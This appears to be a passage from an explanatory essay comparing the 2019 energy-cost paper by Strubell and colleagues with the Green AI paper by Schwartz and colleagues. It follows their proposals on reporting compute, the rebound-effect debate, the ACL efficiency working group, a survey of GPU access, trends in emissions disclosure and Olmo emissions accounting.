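Both groups wanted researchers to report the resources they used to get their results. Strubell and colleagues asked for training time, the computing resources used and a model's sensitivity to its hyperparameters, so that others could tell whether they had the resources to retrain it. Schwartz and colleagues asked for the price of finding, training and running a model, and for the curves of accuracy against budget that Dodge's team was developing. When Henderson and colleagues sampled 100 papers from NeurIPS 2019, only 45 gave some measure of running time, 17 a measure of computation, one a measure of energy and none a measure of carbon.

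A curve of accuracy against computation is more useful than a single figure for computation, because both depend on tuning. Dehghani and colleagues describe an image classifier that learned faster on a short training schedule but was less accurate in the end than on a long one. A team could present the short run as an efficient new method when it had only shortened the training.

Strubell and colleagues had already called for something close to FPO, which looks like the Green AI paper's most distinctive proposal. They wanted a standard, hardware-independent measure of training time, "such as gigaflops required to convergence", meaning the billions of operations a model needs before it stops improving. Schwartz and colleagues do not cite them for this. Schwartz and colleagues developed the idea much further, with a method of calculation and reasons for rejecting the alternatives, and they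 wanted the count to cover all the tuning experiments as well.

The two papers propose quite different remedies for limited access to computing. Strubell and colleagues wanted academics to have more of it, through a shared, government-funded cloud. They calculated that the hardware for LISA, about 58 GPUs, would cost $145,000 to buy, less than half the $350,000 that on-demand cloud rental could have cost. Renting GPUs that the provider may reclaim at any time would have been cheaper than buying, at $103,000, so the case for buying depends on other projects using the machines afterward. The $145,000 also excludes buildings and staff.

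Schwartz and colleagues wanted research that needs little computing to get more recognition. They asked conferences to treat efficiency as an official kind of contribution, and reviewers to give credit for it even when a paper sets no accuracy record. They also praised organizations that release trained models, so that others don't have to pay to train them. These measures cost less than a public cloud and would help a student with a laptop, but not one who wants to study how large models behave during training. A public cloud would help that student, though it could also increase the emissions that worried Strubell and colleagues.

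The energy paper's third request was for more efficient hardware and algorithms. This included software that makes it easy to replace grid search, which tries every combination of settings, with methods that need fewer trials. Schwartz and colleagues similarly suggested stopping unpromising experiments early. They presented Green AI as a "valuable option not an exclusive mandate", and neither group proposed limiting how much computing anyone could use.

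Neither group thought clean electricity was a complete answer. Strubell and colleagues observed that renewable energy is limited and might be better used to heat a family's home. Schwartz and colleagues doubted that buying carbon credits does as much good as using less energy. Patterson and colleagues replied that the supply of renewable energy is not fixed, because Google's contracts normally pay for new wind and solar plants. That is a good answer if nobody would have built the plants without Google's money, but this is hard to prove. All three groups agreed that efficiency should count when conferences judge research.

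### Would efficiency reduce emissions?

Both 2019 papers assume that more efficient methods will reduce the total environmental impact. Strubell later became a prominent critic of that assumption. *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford, 2025) expands on the objection Strubell had raised on the podcast, the Jevons paradox. It is named after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who described in the 1860s how more efficient use of coal led Britain to burn more of it. The 2025 paper again criticizes the forecast by Patterson and colleagues, and it does not cite the Green AI paper.

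The outcome depends on how strongly demand responds. If a task needs a tenth as much energy as before and people do it five times as often, total energy use halves. If they do it 20 times as often, it doubles. Economists call the increase in use a rebound in both cases, but only the second is Jevons' paradox. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) predicts that even a thousandfold improvement in software would be used for longer reasoning and wider deployment.

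For data centers, the record before the AI boom favors the optimists. Patterson and colleagues cite a study in *Science* which found that data centers worldwide used only 6% more energy than in 2010, although their computing capacity had grown by 550%. Luccioni and colleagues accept that efficiency was largely sufficient in the past, and that alarming forecasts from the dot-com years proved wrong. They think AI may be different. Google's emissions rose 48% between 2019 and its 2024 report, mainly because its data centers used more energy. NVIDIA shipped about 3.7 million data center GPUs in one year, over a million more than the year before, even as the chips became more efficient. (They date this to 2024, but the headline of the article they cite gives 2023.)

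These figures show that efficiency has not kept up with growth, but they don't show that efficiency caused the growth. People may be buying more GPUs because AI has become more capable, and energy use might have risen even faster without the efficiency gains. The same problem affects a more recent example in *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026). Google reported that the energy used by the median text prompt to its Gemini apps fell 33-fold within a year, but warned that rising energy demand from AI could make its emissions harder to reduce. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's environmental risks, calls the rebound effect one of the best-supported mechanisms and concludes that the net result is harmful. Luccioni and colleagues are more careful. They call a rise in total consumption "highly plausible" and acknowledge that Jevons' paradox oversimplifies cause and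 effect.

Under the rebound argument, the Green AI paper's two aims, greener research and wider participation, can conflict. If cheaper methods let ten times as many people train models, the field becomes more inclusive but may use more electricity. A laboratory with a fixed budget can also use any savings in E to increase D or H. The 2020 revision counts this as progress, because its goals include better ways to "allocate a given budget to improve performance" as well as ways to spend less. Research can therefore meet the revision's definition of green without lowering emissions.

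Luccioni and colleagues therefore look beyond efficiency to energy labels, compulsory disclosure and policies that raise the price of energy and other resources. Higher prices directly counter the rebound effect by offsetting the fall in cost that encourages extra use. They concede that ideas such as a carbon tax on data centers remain on the fringes of the field.

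## How did the two papers become a pair, and what came of their demands?

The authors were among the first to connect the two papers. Schwartz and colleagues cited the energy paper in July 2019, and Strubell and colleagues cited Green AI in their update for the 2020 AAAI conference. The update referred readers to Green AI for a discussion of efficiency measures and to *Show Your Work* for ways to report how much tuning a model needed. It also included the OpenAI chart, which the original energy paper had not used, and its advice was now addressed to all of AI, as Schwartz and colleagues' had been.

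Strubell and colleagues thanked Schwartz and Dodge for sharing the raw data behind their figures. The survey of what papers aim for now covered 80 papers, 20 from each of four conferences, including AAAI 2019 for the first time. Accuracy was the most common aim by a wide margin there too. Strubell and colleagues also searched the titles of all 1,149 main-track papers at that conference for "efficien" and found it in 40, or about 3.5%. This is a crude test, since researchers can save computing without mentioning it in the title, and an "efficient" method may save data instead.

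### What other researchers cited them for

An early joint citation came from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019), in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, cited both papers for one claim, that scaling up language models has an environmental cost. That is a fair summary of one part of the energy paper, but it leaves out what Schwartz and colleagues had proposed. The DistilBERT team nevertheless did much of what Green AI asked for. They trained a small model to imitate BERT, keeping 97% of its score on a standard set of language tests with 40% fewer parameters, and they published the training cost: eight GPUs for about 90 hours. By their comparison, RoBERTa, a larger relative of BERT, had needed 1,024 GPUs for a day, or 34 times as many GPU-hours. (The 90 hours exclude the training of BERT itself, which DistilBERT depended on.)

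By contrast, OpenAI's report on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), credited only the Green AI paper in its passage on energy use, for the advice to pay attention to the cost and efficiency of models like GPT-3.

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), a widely discussed critique of large language models, drew on the energy paper for emissions and on Green AI for the idea of efficiency as an evaluation metric. Its first recommendation was to weigh environmental and financial costs before building a model. In Science News for Students' *Training AI to be really smart poses risks to climate*, Schwartz welcomed the critique as "a very important discussion". Schwartz did not think the climate impact of training was huge yet, but expected emissions to keep growing.

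In their 2021 paper, Patterson and colleagues credited Green AI, the energy paper and the Henderson study with the idea of making efficiency a criterion for publication, but credited only the energy paper with the advice to publish the number of chips and the training time.

The distinction was less clear a year later, when Patterson and colleagues wrote in the 2022 article that more than 1,250 papers cite the energy paper as the source for machine learning's effect on carbon emissions, naming Green AI and *Stochastic Parrots* as examples. They then explained the 88-fold error, so a reader could easily conclude that Green AI had built on the faulty number, which it never used. The 1,250 figure was probably the energy paper's total citation count, which would include papers that cited it for the cost of research or for its advice on reporting.

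Some of the original authors have since mixed the papers up too. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) cites both for the growing environmental impact of AI, but credits only Green AI for the calculation that turns electricity into carbon emissions. This is the wrong way around, since Strubell had published such a formula in 2019 and Smith had helped to argue against measuring carbon. The mistake may come from an earlier paper by some of the same people, *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025), which correctly took the cost equation from Green AI and combined it with a carbon formula from other work.

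### The working group

By 2021 Strubell and the Green AI authors were collaborating. *Efficient and Equitable Natural Language Processing in the Age of Deep Learning*, by Dodge, Gurevych and colleagues, describes how this came about. Iryna Gurevych, a computer scientist at the Technical University of Darmstadt, visited Schwartz's laboratory and mentioned that she sat on the executive committee of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main professional society for NLP. She suggested trying to change the field through the society. She and Schwartz brought in Strubell, Dodge and Andreas Rücklé, and the group met every week.

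The committee appointed a working group of twelve, including Strubell and every Green AI author except Etzioni. In the autumn of 2021, Arase, Blunsom and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient NLP policy document*, asked the society's members for comments on a draft. They gave the same two reasons as the 2019 papers, access and energy use. The group made three recommendations:

- Conferences should give authors and reviewers instructions on efficiency, and add a question about it to the review form.
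- Every future conference should have a track for efficient methods.
- Conferences should award badges to papers whose authors submit code and data.

The first two put into practice what Schwartz and colleagues had asked conferences to do. None of the three addressed the energy paper's request for a public cloud, which a professional society could hardly have paid for.

The ACL could not enforce its policy either, because each conference has its own program chairs, who change from year to year and can ignore it. Some changes did follow. EMNLP had an efficiency track in 2022, and NAACL, another large NLP conference, awarded 175 badges for code that year, 98 for trained models and 20 for reproducible results. The society's shared reviewing system, which the executive committee controls, gained a checklist that includes a question about authors' computing budgets.

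Dodge presented early statistics on the checklist in June 2022 at a seminar at Dagstuhl, a computer science center in Germany. Reviewers had accepted a higher share of papers whose authors ticked more items. Dodge and colleagues report this as a sign that the checklist was encouraging better research, but careful researchers may both tick more items and write better papers.

Dodge, Gurevych, Schwartz and Strubell organized the seminar, and 28 people took part. Kenneth Heafield of the University of Edinburgh raised a problem for any conference that wants to reward efficiency. Researchers usually compare a new shortcut only with others of the same kind. But shortcuts can be combined, so a new one is useful only if it improves on the best existing combination, and few papers can show that. His partial solution was a shared competition in which teams submit complete, already efficient translation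 systems.

Participants also disagreed about strategy. Jonathan Frankle, then at Harvard, asked why they didn't start their own community. Strubell strongly opposed this and wanted to change the existing field so it wouldn't treat these issues as somebody else's problem. Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face worried less about efficiency, which already interested many people, than about carbon emissions at a time when everyone wanted more GPUs.

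The group published several studies around this time. *Measuring the Carbon Intensity of AI in Cloud Instances* (2022), whose ten authors included Dodge, Schwartz, Smith, Strubell and Luccioni, tracked electricity use in short time steps during the training of language and vision models and multiplied it by the carbon intensity of the region. This was a clear improvement on the energy paper's single American average, but Morrison and colleagues point out that it did not cover failed experiments, water or inference. The group also drafted a review of methods for making language models more efficient, published in 2023 as *Efficient Methods for Natural Language Processing*, with Dodge, Schwartz and Strubell again among the authors.

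### Who had the GPUs?

Both 2019 papers had claimed, with little evidence beyond prices, that the cost of computing keeps researchers out. The working group tested this claim with a questionnaire, which it sent to ACL members and advertised on Twitter for 17 days in July 2021. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (Lee, Puerto and colleagues, 2023) reports the results, and its last three authors are Schwartz, Strubell and Dodge. The 312 respondents, 38.5% of them students, answered up to 19 questions.

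Of the 229 respondents who said how many GPUs they could use, 62% had fewer than eight. Fifteen people had more than 100 each and together accounted for 85.6% of the roughly 11,200 GPUs in the survey. Most respondents (57.4%) had been unable to run an important experiment in the past year because they lacked computing power. Reviewers had asked 30.1% of respondents for experiments they lacked the resources to run, and most of those respondents thought the criticism unjustified.

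The shares are uncertain. One respondent reported 3,000 GPUs, more than a quarter of the total, and two people in the same laboratory could each have counted the same shared machines. Lee and colleagues say that the sample is not representative. They received no answers from Africa, where access may well be worse.

They also found no statistically significant gap in GPU numbers between industry and academia. This is weak evidence that no gap existed, because a few very large values make averages hard to compare, and respondents at large companies did report more GPUs than other groups. Students were more likely than researchers at large companies to say that they lacked the computing to reproduce published results, and this difference was statistically significant.

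Respondents strongly supported most of the proposed changes to reviewing, but were divided on whether authors should have to justify their own spending.

| Proposal | Share in favor |
|---|---|
| Would consider submitting to an efficiency track | 89.8% |
| Reviewers should justify requests for more experiments | 83.7% |
| Small versions of released models would help their work | 75.6% |
| Authors should justify how they spend their computing budget | 41% |

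Of the respondents, 56% were moderately or very concerned about the environment. When asked for the most pressing problems, 75.3% chose training and 59.9% chose model selection, but only 20.2% chose inference. The 2019 papers had also emphasized training and model selection more than inference. At Google, however, inference already used about three-fifths of the energy for machine learning, according to Patterson and colleagues. Respondents from industry, who were more likely to have seen models in heavy use, were more concerned about inference.

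### Disclosure since 2019

Outside academic NLP, reporting improved for a few years and then got worse. In *Misinformation by Omission*, Luccioni and colleagues sorted 754 models released between 2010 and early 2025, all from Epoch AI's list of notable AI models, into three groups. In the first, the developer had published energy use or emissions, even if only as an estimate. In the second, the developer had released the model or enough about its training for outsiders to make an estimate. In the third, the developer had done neither.

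Until 2018, no developer on the list had published energy or emissions figures, though outsiders could have estimated them for 17% of the models. From 2019, developers more often published the figures or enough information to estimate them. Direct disclosure peaked in 2022, at 10% of that year's models, and then fell sharply. By the first quarter of 2025, most new models again had neither kind of disclosure.

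The improvement began in the year the two papers appeared, but they may not have caused it. Companies were also releasing more models for download, which counts as indirect disclosure whatever their reasons. Luccioni and colleagues attribute the decline to commercial secrecy, which increased after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022 without revealing even the model's size.

The 10% figure also reflects a stricter standard than either 2019 paper proposed. A developer could publish the training times and operation counts that the papers called for without mentioning carbon, and would then fall into the middle group. But most developers of notable models in early 2025 disclosed too little to reach even that group.

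Emissions figures are especially scarce for the models that people use most. Luccioni and colleagues looked at OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers send requests to many companies' models. Of its 20 most popular models in May 2025, only Meta's Llama 3.3 70B came with emissions figures, and emissions could be estimated for three others. Models with no disclosure processed 84% of the text, while Llama processed 2%. OpenRouter's customers are not typical users, and its figures leave out people who use ChatGPT directly. Including them would probably raise the undisclosed share, since OpenAI's main models were among those with no disclosure.

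Luccioni and colleagues no longer expect researchers' good habits to be enough, so they want buyers to demand energy data in their contracts and governments to make reporting compulsory. Companies would have to count emissions from the local grid, so they could not report zero by buying renewable energy certificates. Luccioni and colleagues answer the objection that disclosure would help competitors by noting that food companies print their ingredients on the packet and still compete.

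### Counting the experiments

The fullest answers to the 2019 demands have come from the Allen Institute for AI, where Dodge worked and Smith and Strubell held positions alongside their university posts. In the 2025 paper, Morrison and colleagues, including Dodge and Strubell, calculated the emissions from a series of the institute's OLMo language models with up to 13 billion active parameters. They pointed out that developers usually report the resources used in one training run, E · D in the Green AI equation, and leave out H, the number of experiments. They counted 813 development runs, which emitted 159 metric tons of CO2e. The whole project, including hardware manufacturing, emitted 493 tons.

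Morrison and colleagues repeated the exercise in May 2026 for Olmo 3, a newer family with 7 and 32 billion parameters.

| Part of the Olmo 3 project | GPU-hours | CO2e (metric tons) |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | 1.49 million | 647 |
| Experiments and failed runs | 6.85 million | 2,757 |
| Generating training data, on a different type of chip | 4.87 million | 675 |
| Manufacturing the hardware | n/a | 172 |
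| Total | 13.2 million | 4,251 |

Leaving aside data generation, development took 82.2% of the GPU-hours. Reporting only the final training runs, as developers normally do, would have left out 85% of the emissions. This supports the energy paper's claim that experiments use more computing than the final run, though the multiple is far below the 2,000 in Strubell's small academic project. Experiments probably outweigh final runs at other laboratories too. Epoch AI estimated from financial disclosures that final training runs make up only 10–23% of spending on research computing at three large AI companies.

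Morrison and colleagues describe the 82.2% as a rise from about 50% in 2025, but the earlier share was lower. The 50% in the 2025 paper compared emissions from development with those from the final runs. Development's share of all GPU-hours was 41% (680,000 of 1.65 million), so that share has doubled. But the roughly eightfold growth in total emissions partly reflects better accounting. The 2026 calculation adds 74% to the GPUs' electricity to cover the rest of the servers and other equipment, which the 2025 calculation left out. With the old method, emissions would have grown about fivefold.

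Much of the extra work comes from post-training, the stages that turn a model that predicts text into one that follows instructions or reasons step by step. Post-training the larger reasoning model used 17 times as much energy as post-training the ordinary version, because the reasoning model had to write and learn from very long practice answers. Its final post-training used about 98 megawatt-hours, compared with 1,515 for the base model that both versions share. Experiments before the final training took more than 91% of the GPU-hours in every post-training stage.

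The 2026 paper calls such costs "almost entirely unreported". It argues that its own accounts refute the claim that detailed reporting is impractical, and asks developers to publish at least one number, the ratio of development cost to final training cost. A company that already tracks its GPU-hours could do this with little effort, but the ratio would reveal something about how the company does research, so secrecy is probably the bigger obstacle. In 2025, Dodge, Strubell and their coauthors had written that those who train the largest models must bear responsibility for reporting and reducing the impact.

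Olmo 3 also gives an idea of how much access has improved. A researcher with eight of the H100 GPUs that the institute used, more than most of the survey's respondents had in 2021, would need 21 years for the final training runs and 119 years for the experiments as well. But because the institute releases its models, that researcher can start from the finished 7-billion-parameter base and repeat the final post-training of its ordinary version in about three weeks. Schwartz and colleagues expected this benefit from released models, and for most academics it has mattered more than any increase in their own computing power.

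The public computing that Strubell and colleagues wanted exists in some form. The Olmo team generated its training data on Frontier, a U.S. Department of Energy supercomputer. But that computing time went to one large, well-staffed project, while the energy paper proposed a shared academic cloud for researchers with no such project to join.
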